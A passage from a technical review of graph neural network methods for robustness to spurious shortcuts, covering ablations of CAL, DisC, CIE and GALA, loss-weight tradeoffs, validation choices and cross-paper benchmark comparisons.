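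The full results give a rough idea of what separation and reweighting achieved together. On the coloured-digit graphs, average accuracy over the three bias levels was 31.0% for the plain GCN, 56.1% for the graph version of Lee and colleagues' method, and 74.7% for DisC. Since swapping seldom helped Lee and colleagues' method, most of its 25-point gain over the GCN probably came from its separate encoders and reweighting. As in the image experiments, nobody has isolated the contribution of separation.

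### Removing each loss in turn

CIE, the node-labelling method, combines a dependence penalty with random addition. Chen and colleagues removed each in turn, so they tested recombination without a separation loss, which the ablations of CAL, Lee and colleagues' method and DisC did not. Each component alone usually improved accuracy, "but not stably", and the combination did better and was more consistent. The paper also reports this comparison in a chart.

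Not all of CIE's gain comes from correcting bias. With GAT as the encoder, CIE raised accuracy on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, from 80.28% to 82.28% without any added bias. When the training set overrepresented nodes whose labels differed from their neighbours' labels, the gains were 1.97, 0.76 and 2.46 points at increasing levels of bias, about the same as without it. When the researchers instead introduced bias by deleting edges from the training graph, the gain rose with the share of edges deleted, reaching 4.05 points at 80%.

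Zhang and colleagues ran the most complete ablation of CAL's loss terms when they introduced ECAL, the variant that uses edge features. In each model, they removed the uniform loss, the recombination loss, or both. Removing both leaves the attention layers in place but trains them only to classify correctly, a control that the original CAL paper lacks. Removing the terms had little effect on CAL's accuracy but lowered ECAL's.

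This result weakens the case that CAL works because of its losses, but it comes from a different kind of shift. Zhang and colleagues changed the balance of labels between the training and test data, not the relation between a known shortcut and the label. On one of the datasets, ogbg-molhiv, plain GCN and CAL with GCN both reached 80.1%, so CAL produced no gain to explain. The losses could still matter when a shortcut no longer predicts the label in the test data.

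### Improving either part of CAL

CAL+ adds a memory bank and prototypes to the method. The memory bank stores trivial vectors from several batches, so that each causal vector can be recombined with a wider variety of them. Prototypes are typical causal vectors, one for each class, and an extra loss pulls every causal vector towards the prototype of its class. Sui and colleagues tested the two additions separately on data in which the relation between a trivial property and the label changes. In Motif, the trivial property is graph size. Molhiv is a molecular dataset with two versions, one for size and one for scaffold (the molecule's core structure). CMNIST contains graphs of coloured digits.

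| Method | Motif, size | Molhiv, size | Molhiv, scaffold | CMNIST, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.75 | 63.26 | 72.33 | 42.87 |
| CAL | 66.64 | 62.36 | 72.61 | 42.48 |
| CAL with memory bank | 85.02 | 83.04 | 72.72 | 46.42 |
| CAL with prototypes | 83.54 | 85.17 | 72.62 | 46.16 |
| CAL+ (both additions) | 86.24 | 83.33 | 73.05 | 46.55 |

The Molhiv figures are ROC-AUC in percent, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The other figures are accuracies.

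CAL scored below ordinary training in five of the paper's seven graph classification tests, even though it included both separation and recombination and had a larger network. Having both components therefore does not guarantee a gain.

The improvement from the memory bank suggests that a lack of varied partners limited CAL's recombination. Accuracy rose as the bank grew to about six batches and then levelled off. But the prototypes gave almost the same improvement without adding new partners, and using both brought little more. Better recombination and more consistent causal vectors seem to solve much the same problem in these data. Sui and colleagues added the prototypes to a model that already recombined vectors, so we cannot tell from the results whether prototypes would help without recombination.

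The effects of individual components can be harder to isolate in newer methods. CCAGNN, by Job and colleagues, reverses CAL's shuffle by keeping an example's non-causal features and replacing its causal ones. It also adds noise, masks features, alters edges, and trains four prediction branches with several further losses. Job and colleagues report that it outperforms leading models on six datasets, but comparing whole methods doesn't show how much separation or recombination contributed to the lead.

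### The combined evidence

The table lists the ablations most relevant to the question. The numbers are accuracies in percent. Where the paper gives a result only in a chart, the table describes it in words. A dash marks a model that the paper did not test.

| Method and data | Neither | Separation only | Recombination only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL with GCN, synthetic graphs, b = 0.9 | 86.00 | – (ordered addition scored between neither and both) | – | 93.31 |
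| CAL+ with GCN, synthetic graphs, b = 0.9 | 86.00 | – (ordered addition scored between neither and both) | – | 93.06 |
| Lee and colleagues, coloured digits | 52.09 | 74.03, with reweighting | – | 81.73 |
| Lee and colleagues, textured photographs | 25.82 | 27.73, with reweighting | – | 36.49 or 52.31 |
| Lee and colleagues, faces | 56.87 | 59.40, with reweighting | – | 63.87 |
| DisC with GCN, coloured-digit graphs, average of three bias levels | 31.0 | below both, with reweighting | – | 74.7 |
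| CIE with GAT, Cora, strongest label selection bias | 73.81 | usually above neither | usually above neither | 76.27 |
| CAL, molecules with label imbalance | close to both | close to both | close to both | little gain from the losses |

Only the CIE and ECAL papers tested recombination without a separation loss, and neither gives a number for the result. The ECAL paper is the only one that removed both losses while keeping the same architecture, but it did not test on data that break a shortcut. The evidence is fairly consistent that recombination helps when the test data break a shortcut and the split between causal and trivial features is good. Whether a uniform loss or dependence penalty helps by itself under such a shift is largely untested.

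### A clean ablation

CAL's synthetic graphs would be a convenient place to fill the gap, because the researcher knows which nodes belong to the shape and can set the bias level. Six models would be enough:

| Model | Uniform loss | Term with classifier Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | none | none |
| CAL architecture, ordinary training | off | off |
| Separation only | on | off |
| Recombination only | off | random partners |
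| Full CAL | on | random partners |
| Ordered addition | on | own trivial vector |

The difference between the plain GCN and the CAL architecture under ordinary training measures the effect of the extra layers and attention. Adding the uniform loss then measures the effect of separation alone. If recombination depends on separation, random partners should help more with the uniform loss than without it. The difference between full CAL and ordered addition measures the effect of shuffling with the same number of loss terms.

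Each model would need the same tuning effort and several runs with different random seeds. The researcher would also have to choose the loss weights without using the test set. This is awkward in CAL's design because the validation set has the same bias as the training set, so a model that uses the background may score better on it. A separate validation set with a different bias level would help if it were available for tuning every model.

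The unbiased test set also hides part of the effect. Half of its graphs have the background that was usual for their class in training, so relying on the background does no harm there. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on faces that were exceptions to the shortcut. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of graph would show whether a gain comes from ignoring the background or from recognising shapes better in general.

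If the uniform loss did not improve robustness, separation might not help, or the loss might not have separated the features, for instance because the trivial classifier learned to give the same output for every input. The researcher could distinguish these explanations by adding a model whose masks follow the known shapes exactly. If that model were robust and the one with the uniform loss were not, the problem would be how the loss separates the features.

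The experiment would need little compute. Sui and colleagues report that CAL took 6.67 minutes to train on the synthetic graphs, so ten runs of each of the six models at three bias levels would take about 20 hours on a single graphics card like theirs, before tuning.

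## How the loss weights trade accuracy against robustness

Removing a loss term in an ablation is the same as setting its weight λ to zero. As λ rises, training lowers the penalty further but allows more prediction error. A linear model with a single penalty is simple enough to show exactly the effect of this tradeoff when the data change.

### A worked example

Let the label y be a number with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model have two features:

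c = y + noise of variance 1

s = y + noise of variance 0.25

The two noise terms are independent. The feature c is causal in the looser sense, because its relation to y never changes. The feature s is a shortcut. It follows y more closely than c does in the training data, but its sign flips in the test data. The model predicts ŷ = w_c c + w_s s. The designer knows which feature is the shortcut and penalises its coefficient:

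total loss = average of (y − ŷ)² + λ w_s²

Inserting the definitions of c and s gives the two errors:

training error = (1 − w_c − w_s)² + w_c² + 0.25 w_s²

test error = (1 − w_c + w_s)² + w_c² + 0.25 w_s²

Training minimises the first error plus the penalty. Setting the derivatives of that sum to zero gives

w_c = 1 − w_c − w_s

(0.25 + λ) w_s = 1 − w_c − w_s

and therefore w_s = 1 / (1.5 + 2λ) and w_c = (1 − w_s) / 2. Without a penalty, the coefficients are 0.67 on the shortcut and 0.17 on the causal feature. As λ grows, they approach 0 and 0.5.

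If the designer mistakes c for the shortcut and penalises w_c instead, the same steps give w_c = 1 / (6 + 5λ) and w_s = 0.8 (1 − w_c).

| λ | Training error, penalty on s | Test error, penalty on s | Training error, penalty on c | Test error, penalty on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.39 | 0.17 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.01 | 0.17 | 2.82 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 3.28 |
| limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.40 |

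For comparison, a model that always predicts 0 has an error of 1.

The loss weight λ controls how much the penalty changes the model, but no value of λ corrects for penalizing the wrong feature. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cuts the test error by 77% if the penalty is on the shortcut and increases it by 37% if the penalty is on the causal feature.

Training error is also lower when the penalty is on the wrong feature than when it is on the right one, at every positive λ. New examples from the same source would give the same ranking. Even with the penalty on the right feature, training error is lowest at λ = 0, where the penalty has no effect.

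The best penalty strength depends on the test data. Suppose the shortcut weakens instead of reversing, so that s = 0.5y + noise. The test error is then 0.389 without a penalty, 0.375 at λ = 0.25, 0.398 at λ = 1, and 0.500 in the limit of infinite λ. A strong penalty is worse than none because it discards a feature that is still useful. In this example, a finite λ is best while the shortcut remains positively related to the label, and the largest possible λ is best if the relation disappears or reverses.

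The designer of the linear model chose which coefficient to penalise, but in CAL the part that holds the shortcut depends on training, and the loss weights are the same whichever part it is.

### Sweeps of CAL's two weights

Sui and colleagues varied CAL's loss weights on two biased synthetic datasets and two real ones, using GCN as the encoder. They fixed one weight at 0.5 and varied the other from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Accuracy was highest when λ1, the weight of the uniform loss, was between 0.3 and 0.7. Accuracy was more sensitive to λ2, the weight of the recombination loss. It was highest when λ2 was between about 0.3 and 0.5, and fell sharply as λ2 rose from 0.5 to 0.8.

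The paper does not explain these declines, but the loss terms suggest some causes. If λ1 is too small, the uniform loss hardly affects the masks, and predictive nodes can stay in the trivial graph. If λ1 is too large, it may push training towards an empty trivial graph or a trivial classifier that ignores its input. Once the classifier ignores its input, increasing λ1 further has no effect, which could be one reason accuracy varied less with λ1 than with λ2.

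With a small λ2, the recombined examples have little influence on the encoder. With a large one, the encoder trains mainly for the classifier Φ, which does not make the final prediction, and an imperfect split does more harm. The synthetic data have four equally common shapes, so a random partner has a different shape three times out of four. If the partner's trivial vector still contains information about its shape, that information usually conflicts with the label. Training on some of these conflicts may help remove shape information from the trivial vector, but giving them too much weight before the masks have improved may only add noise.

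The drop in accuracy is surprisingly sharp for such a small change in λ2. With λ1 at 0.5, raising λ2 from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the recombination loss's share of the combined weight from 25% to 35%. Variation between training runs could account for part of the drop.

The improved method, CAL+, did not show this decline. Sui and colleagues varied its recombination weight from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. Performance rose until the weight reached 0.6 and then stayed about level, even at 2.0, where the recombination loss counted twice as much as the classification loss. The prototypes may have made the causal vectors consistent enough to withstand strong recombination, or the memory bank may have supplied better partners for them. Sui and colleagues did not repeat the sweep with each addition alone, so either explanation is possible.

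Changing one weight at a time can also miss interactions between the weights. For example, the best λ2 might be higher at λ1 = 0.2 than at λ1 = 0.5, and the published sweeps would not reveal it. For the main CAL results, Sui and colleagues searched both weights from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, which allows up to 100 pairs. CAL+ has three weights, so the same grid contains 1,000 combinations, before counting different memory bank sizes.

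A good weight for one loss is a poor guide to the right weight for another, because the losses have different ranges. CAL's uniform loss has no upper limit, ECAL's reversed version does, and normalised HSIC cannot exceed 1. A weight of 0.5 therefore has a different effect in each case, and these weights do not carry over to methods that use real interventional data or to reward models. The effect of a fixed weight can also change during training. As the classification loss approaches zero, its gradients usually shrink, so a penalty that has not fallen as quickly gains influence.

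### Why the loss terms conflict

*Unifying invariant and variant features for graph out-of-distribution* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy problem to show what goes wrong at each extreme of the trade-off. Each graph is labelled "house" or "grid" according to the shape it contains. The paper describes methods that balance low prediction error against alignment, which means matching the features of the original graph to those of its causal part or of an altered copy.

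The ideal piece of the graph for the network to pick occurs in every house and in no grid. If prediction error gets too much weight, the network tends to pick a piece that is sufficient for the label but not necessary. Such a piece occurs only in houses, but some houses lack it, and the network misclassifies them. If alignment gets too much weight, the network tends to pick a piece that most or all houses share, which is necessary but not sufficient because grids may contain it too.

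Chen, Cai and colleagues replace the balancing act with a score for how necessary and sufficient a feature is. They derive a lower bound on it that needs only observed data, under the assumption that the feature and the label have no common cause. For a feature that is either present or absent, the bound simplifies to

P(label | feature present) − P(label | feature absent)

or to zero if this difference is negative. Suppose half the graphs are houses. A piece found in 60% of houses and no grids scores 0.71. A piece found in all houses and 60% of grids scores 0.63, and the ideal piece scores 1.

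This score separates good causal pieces from poor ones, but not causal pieces from shortcuts. In the 90/80 example, the rings score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the nitro group scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Chen, Cai and colleagues therefore assume that another method has already found the causal part, and apply the score within it. They also point out that some labels have no ideal piece. For example, any piece that all grids share may also occur in houses. So they add a second classifier that uses trivial features, and adapt it to unlabelled test data.

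Even when a good compromise exists, adding up weighted losses may not find it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, study this problem for penalties that compare several environments. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model improves one loss without worsening another. All three models in this invented example are Pareto optimal:

| Model | Training error | Penalty | Total loss |
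|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 + λ |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6λ |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 + 0.1λ |

Model A has the lowest total when λ is below 1, and model C has the lowest when λ is above 1. Model B never has the lowest total; at λ = 1 its total is 1.2, while A and C tie at 1.1. In a sweep over λ, the selected model would therefore jump from A to C, skipping B even if B were the most robust. The linear example has no such gap because both of its losses are convex, but neural network losses are generally not convex.

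Sometimes the intended predictor is not Pareto optimal. Chen, Zhou and colleagues give a case with two training environments in which the stable feature is wrong 10% of the time, while the spurious feature is wrong 11% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. The practical version of the penalty from Arjovsky and colleagues is zero for both the intended predictor and another that still uses the spurious feature. The second predictor has lower training error, so its total loss is lower at every λ. As in the linear example, tuning λ cannot fix the problem because it comes from what the penalty measures.

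To fix this, they add a second penalty, the variance of the prediction error across environments, which rules out the unwanted predictor in this case. They also replace the fixed weights with an optimiser called PAIR. PAIR starts with ordinary training, then recalculates the weights at each step to approach a balance the researcher has specified. In most experiments, they gave the two penalties preferences of 10¹⁰ and 10¹², relative to 1 for prediction error.

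| Training method | Coloured digits | Modified coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.1 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| Penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues | 67.3 ± 1.9 | 76.8 ± 3.2 |
| Variance penalty | 68.6 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 1.3 |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 81.6 ± 2.0 |
| Both penalties, PAIR | 69.2 ± 0.7 | 83.7 ± 1.2 |

The figures are test accuracies in percent over ten runs. With fixed weights, combining the penalties did slightly worse than using the variance penalty alone, as one would expect if two weights are harder to tune than one. PAIR made up the difference, but it beat the variance penalty alone by less than a percentage point on both datasets. Choosing the right penalty mattered more here than how the weights were adjusted. On six datasets with realistic shifts, PAIR had the best average rank of nine methods, although ordinary training beat it on two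 of them.

These penalties require environment records, which CAL does not use. However, graph separation methods can also adjust their loss weights during training. *A Twist for Graph Classification* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses multi-objective gradient descent to balance the terms of a loss that separates causal from non-causal information, and reports better robustness under several kinds of shift. An adaptive method of this kind can prevent one term from dominating another, but it provides no way to determine whether the part labelled causal contains the nitro group or the rings.

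### Choosing weights without test-like data

Researchers usually choose a loss weight by training with several values and keeping the model that does best on validation data. When those data come from the same source as the training data, they contain the same shortcut. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that models with high validation accuracy often did poorly on the test set, and attributes much of this to the spurious correlation in the validation data. CAL's synthetic validation sets are likewise as biased as its training sets.

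In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared three ways of choosing settings for the same algorithms. They drew 20 random settings for each algorithm and test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table gives the algorithms' accuracies on coloured digits, averaged over three choices of test environment.

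| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 |

The penalty adds almost 12 points if the researcher tunes it on test-like data and nothing if the validation data resemble the training data. Each row uses the same networks and penalty, so the useful settings were available, but ordinary validation did not select them. Leaving out one environment at a time did even worse. The dataset has only three environments, so reserving one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training, and the penalty has nothing to compare.

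Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to choose its settings, because that choice depends on assumptions about the test data just as the algorithm does. They also recommend that researchers who tune on test data say so and limit their access to it. By the first recommendation, CAL is incomplete, since its paper gives a range of weights to search but no rule for choosing among them when the validation data share the shortcut.

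One possible rule is to select models by their penalty as well as their accuracy. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tried this on a version of the coloured digits. With Arjovsky and colleagues' penalty, the rule raised accuracy from 9.9% to 24.2% in the environment where colour reverses, but lowered it from 72.3% to 67.4% and from 72.6% to 64.8% in the other two. This improves the worst case, but 24.2% is still far below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The rule also assumes that a low penalty indicates a good model. In CAL, a trivial classifier that ignores its input has a uniform loss of zero, so the rule would favour a model that had failed to separate the features.

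More recent papers recognise the problem but disagree about how to solve it. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, relies mainly on validation data from the training sources. It also reports results tuned on test data, but warns that they may be too optimistic. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends tuning on data like the test set, arguing that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a small sample from the target setting. *PEER pressure* (2025) tunes on test data too, but also considers a validation set made by altering training images, which works only if the alterations resemble the real shift.

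The argument for using a small target sample is persuasive when such a sample exists. A hundred labelled examples give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of about four points, which is enough to distinguish a model with 80% accuracy from one with 10%, as in the nitro group example, but not to choose between weights of 0.4 and 0.5. In a benchmark meant to test unseen environments, however, tuning on a target sample leaks information about the test environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test environments at once, because it is harder to fit the settings to all of them.

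A compromise is to validate on data that resemble neither the training set nor the test set. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) lists this as a separate strategy, though it still uses test-like data for the coloured digits. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes experiments with a validation environment where the strength of the spurious correlation is between that of the training and test environments.

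The linear example shows how much such an environment can help. Suppose the researcher validates on data in which the shortcut is half as strong, s = 0.5y + noise. Validation error is then lowest with the penalty on s and λ = 0.25. The researcher can now tell which feature to penalise, which was not possible from the training data, but the chosen penalty is too small. When the shortcut reverses in the test data, the chosen model has an error of 1.69, compared with 2.39 for ordinary training and 0.50 for the best weight. The researcher would have chosen the best weight if the shortcut had been unrelated to the label in the validation data.

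Researchers are still studying how to choose settings. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) studies hyperparameter selection, and *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) deals with the related choice of when to stop training. Whatever data researchers use for validation, they have to tune ordinary training on the same data. In the experiments of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, access to test-like data raised the accuracy of ordinary training on coloured digits from 52.0% to 58.5% without any penalty term.

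## Comparisons run by other researchers

Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so results from other groups are a useful check on CAL and DisC. Chen and colleagues tested both methods when they introduced GALA. Low scores for CAL and DisC suited them, because they were promoting their own method and arguing that earlier ones fail without further assumptions. However, they included a control that the original CAL experiments lacked.

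All the methods used the same type of encoder. Nearly all the graph methods also shared one architecture, in which one network scores the edges of a graph and another predicts the label from the graph weighted by those scores. The control is this architecture trained only to minimise prediction error. A difference between CAL and the control therefore mostly reflects CAL's loss terms.

### How GALA works

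GALA uses the mistakes of its assistant model to find the causal piece. If most houses in the training graphs come with a grid and most cycles with a hexagon, an assistant that has learned these backgrounds will misclassify a house with a hexagon as a cycle.

GALA then compares pairs of graphs to train an extractor, which selects the causal part of each graph. The part it selects from the misclassified house should resemble the part it selects from a house with a grid, which has the same label but received a different prediction from the assistant. It should differ from the part it selects from a cycle with a hexagon, which has a different label but received the same prediction. The first pair share the house and the second pair share the hexagon, so selecting the house lowers the loss.

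GALA extends CIGA, which makes its comparison without an assistant and so tends to select the shortcut when the shortcut is the stronger piece. Neither comparison constrains the trivial part, which is the rest of the graph.

### Weak and strong shortcuts

Chen and colleagues first tested the methods on two-piece graphs with three classes: house, cycle and crane. Each dataset is identified by a pair of numbers, such as {0.8, 0.6}, which give the strength of the causal piece's relation to the label and then the strength of the shortcut's. In the test graphs, the shortcut carries no information about the label, so a model that used only the shortcut would score about 33%. The table shows accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over five random seeds. The oracle's accuracy is roughly what was attainable.

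| Method | Causal 0.8, shortcut 0.6 | Causal 0.8, shortcut 0.7 | Causal 0.8, shortcut 0.9 | Causal 0.7, shortcut 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.33 ± 0.47 | 75.65 ± 1.62 | 51.37 ± 1.20 | 42.73 ± 3.82 | 61.77 |
| Control (shared architecture) | 83.84 ± 0.59 | 83.05 ± 0.20 | 53.37 ± 1.32 | 38.28 ± 1.71 | 64.63 |
| CAL | 76.98 ± 6.03 | 62.95 ± 8.58 | 51.57 ± 6.33 | 46.23 ± 3.93 | 59.43 |
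| DisC | 60.47 ± 17.9 | 54.29 ± 15.0 | 45.06 ± 7.82 | 39.42 ± 8.59 | 49.81 |
| CIGA | 84.03 ± 0.53 | 83.21 ± 0.30 | 57.87 ± 3.38 | 43.62 ± 3.20 | 67.18 |
| GALA | 84.27 ± 0.34 | 83.65 ± 0.44 | 76.42 ± 3.53 | 72.50 ± 1.06 | 79.21 |
| Oracle | 84.73 ± 0.36 | 85.42 ± 0.25 | 84.28 ± 0.15 | 78.38 ± 0.19 | 83.20 |

The paper prints an average of 50.81 for DisC, but its four results average 49.81.

When the shortcut is weaker than the causal piece, the control scores within three points of the oracle, so a loss term can add little. When the shortcut is stronger, the control falls to 53% and 38%, and only GALA stays close to the oracle. GREA, which recombines pieces of graphs, scores within about three points of the control on all four datasets. Recombination does not help when the shortcut is strong, which fits the theory that it reinforces whatever split the model has already made.

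CAL scored 7, 20 and 2 points below the control on the first three datasets and 8 points above it on the last. Its loss terms thus seem to help when the shortcut is strongest, but CAL was still 32 points below the oracle on that last dataset. CAL's average was also below that of ordinary training without the shared architecture.

DisC scored below ordinary training on both of the last two datasets, although they should suit it, because its biased branch is meant to learn the stronger, spurious piece first. Chen and colleagues suggest that DisC destroys too much of what the model has learned. They also replaced DisC's soft edge mask with one that keeps a quarter of the edges, because the soft mask performed very badly on these graphs.

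CAL's results varied much more between seeds than the control's. On {0.8, 0.7}, CAL's mean score was 63%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. If some runs had learned only the causal piece and scored about 85%, while the others had learned only the shortcut and scored about 33%, the same mean would imply a standard deviation of about 25 points. Most runs therefore probably learned some mixture of the two.

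Halder and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 to promote their own method, RIG. CAL averaged 61.1% and ordinary training 61.2%. CAL's standard deviation reached 13.7 points on {0.8, 0.7}, where its mean was nearly eight points higher than in the earlier comparison. GALA scored 64.4% on {0.7, 0.9}, below the 72.5% originally reported, but still beat ordinary training by 22 points. Halder and colleagues therefore reproduced GALA's advantage under a strong shortcut, although they found a smaller one.

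### Realistic shifts

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on eight datasets that are more realistic. Six come from DrugOOD, a benchmark for predicting how strongly molecules bind to proteins, in which the training and test molecules differ in size, scaffold or the assay used to measure them. The other two contain graphs of coloured digits and of sentences. The DrugOOD figures below are average ROC-AUCs in percent, where random ranking scores 50, and the digit and sentence figures are accuracies.

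| Method | Six drug datasets | Coloured digits | Sentences | Average of all eight | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.54 | 21.56 | 81.54 | 65.79 | 6.50 |
| Control (shared architecture) | 69.45 | 20.96 | 82.55 | 65.03 | 7.13 |
| Variance penalty, random environments | 70.89 | 30.71 | 81.11 | 67.15 | 5.25 |
| CAL | 70.42 | 23.68 | 82.38 | 66.07 | 5.38 |
| DisC | 55.66 | 50.26 | 76.51 | 57.59 | 12.4 |
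| GALA | 72.76 | 68.94 | 83.60 | 73.64 | 1.00 |

DisC's average is again recalculated from its individual results, since the paper prints 56.59.

CAL beat ordinary training on six of the eight datasets, but its average was only 0.28 points higher. The variance penalty ranked slightly above CAL, even though its environments were meaningless. The researchers had no environment records, so they split the training data in half at random.

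DisC had the lowest average of all the methods but the second-highest score on coloured digits. In that dataset, colour agrees with the label in about 85% of the training graphs and 10% of the test graphs, while digit shape agrees in 75% of both. Models trained the ordinary way rely mostly on colour and do worse than guessing. DisC scored 50.26%, about what guessing would achieve with two equally common classes, so it seems to have stopped using colour without learning to use shape.

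A method like DisC helps when the easiest feature is a shortcut whose relationship to the label reverses in the test data, but it does harm when that feature is worth keeping, which may be why it scored only 51 to 62 on the drug datasets. The model also needs something else it can learn once the shortcut is removed. The coloured-digit graphs in DisC's own paper met this condition because shape determined the label perfectly, and the method did far better there than guessing among ten digits.

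GALA scored highest of the methods tested on all eight datasets, but about three quarters of its average lead over ordinary training comes from the coloured digits. On the other seven datasets, the lead averages 2.2 points.

In the comparison by Halder and colleagues, CAL averaged 70.9 on the six drug datasets and ordinary training averaged 68.3. CAL's own average was only half a point higher than in the earlier comparison, so its gain looks larger mainly because the baseline was lower. On EC50-assay, ordinary training scored 76.4 in the earlier comparison and 69.3 in this one. Qiu and colleagues report 67.4 for ordinary training on a dataset of the same name. These differences are larger than most of the gains the papers report for new methods.

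### Graph benchmarks

Benchmarks can provide a more neutral comparison when the researchers who run them have no method of their own to promote. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) tested ten methods on 11 graph datasets in *GOOD* and distinguished two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the test data contain new values of a trivial feature, such as a colour that never appeared in training. Under concept shift, trivial features seen in training relate differently to the label, as the rings do in the 90/80 example.

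The benchmark did not include CAL or DisC, but it included DIR, which uses recombination as GREA does. DIR beat ordinary training in only 3 of the 20 out-of-distribution tests on whole graphs, all three of them concept shifts. Its largest gain, from 63.3 to 72.6 ROC-AUC, came on molecules when the relation between their size and the label changed. But on coloured digits under concept shift, its accuracy was 22.7%, compared with 42.9% for ordinary training. Gui and colleagues explain that DIR recombines existing features but creates no new ones, so it helps little with covariate shift.

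GroupDRO, a reweighting method that gives the most weight to the environment with the highest training loss, had the best result in 8 of the 34 out-of-distribution tests (counting those on single nodes), more than any other method. Its margins were usually small, though, and it needs a record of each training example's environment. Gui and colleagues conclude that current methods can improve robustness, "but not significantly".

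More recent comparisons are more favourable to some separation methods. Qiu and colleagues give results for 13 tests from GOOD and DrugOOD, with three runs per method. DIR scored below ordinary training in 12 of them. GIL, which selects a stable subgraph and uses the remainder to infer environments, scored below it in ten. But EQuAD and LIRS, two newer methods that use self-supervised learning to capture the spurious features, beat ordinary training in all 13, by margins from less than one point to more than 20. Qiu and colleagues were promoting another method, IDG, which also beat ordinary training in every test.

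Methods without this kind of separation can also produce large gains. *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) presents E2A, which fine-tunes a graph network and its classifier using energy-based data augmentation. The paper reports gains over ordinary training of up to 24.5 points on a synthetic dataset and 12.7 points on EC50-assay. IDG's gains on the datasets of the same names were 19.8 and 13.2 points.

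*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting how well models will perform on new data, states that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ordinary training. This claim summarises earlier work, not the benchmark's own experiments. GALA's results in two groups' experiments show that the claim is too broad for data with a known, strong shortcut.

### Images and sentences

Simple reweighting can outperform separation on images when the training data include labelled exceptions to the shortcut. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared their separation method, SupER, with several others on Waterbirds, a set of images of waterbirds and landbirds, usually in front of matching backgrounds. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

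In one version of the training data, about 95% of the backgrounds match the bird. In the other, all of them do.

| Method | 95% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9 ± 1.5 | 46.4 ± 6.9 |
| Giving rare groups more weight | 89.3 ± 1.5 | 56.4 ± 2.3 |
| GroupDRO | 87.2 ± 1.3 | 56.5 ± 1.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 79.1 ± 2.5 | 61.5 ± 2.8 |
| SupER | 84.4 ± 2.3 | 79.7 ± 1.7 |

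When bird and background match in 95% of the training images, giving rare groups more weight beats SupER by about five points, but it requires background labels. When they match in every image, there are no exceptions to reweight. The training labels would then be the same if the task were to classify backgrounds, so they alone are not enough to identify the bird as the causal feature.

SupER gets the missing information from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP highlights the parts of an image that correspond to a word such as "bird". SupER trains one part of its representation to use those regions and the other to use the rest, and makes its final prediction from the first part alone. Its success therefore shows the value of combining separation with outside knowledge, but doesn't show that a separation loss is enough by itself. In tests on another image dataset, worst-group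 accuracy rose and then fell as the weight of CLIP's guidance increased, and larger shifts required a larger weight.

Liu and colleagues also warn that researchers may have overfitted their methods to Waterbirds. Ordinary training on images with the backgrounds removed reached 85.6% on the version with a 95% match, but several methods that use the full images scored higher. Ignoring the background should not, by itself, produce a better score than removing it.

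The graph benchmarks offer only limited evidence about text, which comes from sentences converted into graphs of their grammar. Chen and colleagues found that CAL beat ordinary training on these graphs by 0.8 points, less than the variation between seeds. Gui and colleagues found that DIR scored 3.7 points below ordinary training when sentence length shifted, while Qiu and colleagues found that it scored one point above ordinary training on their version of this test.

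### Tuning, seeds and unknown causal features

A comparison between methods that share an encoder can still be unfair if some methods are tuned more than others. Chen and colleagues tried three penalty weights for CAL and three values of q, the generalised cross-entropy parameter, for DisC. For GALA, they searched seven weights, two types of assistant and two ways of using its output, which gives 28 possible combinations, not including the choice of how often to repeat rare examples.

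The difference in tuning can create a lead even between equally good methods. Suppose the scores of a method's settings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two points, and validation ranks the settings correctly. The best of three random settings will then be about 1.7 points above the average, and the best of 28 about 4.0 points above it. This 2.3-point difference is about the size of GALA's lead over ordinary training on the seven realistic datasets without coloured digits. It is much too small to explain GALA's lead of 25 to 30 points on graphs with a strong shortcut.

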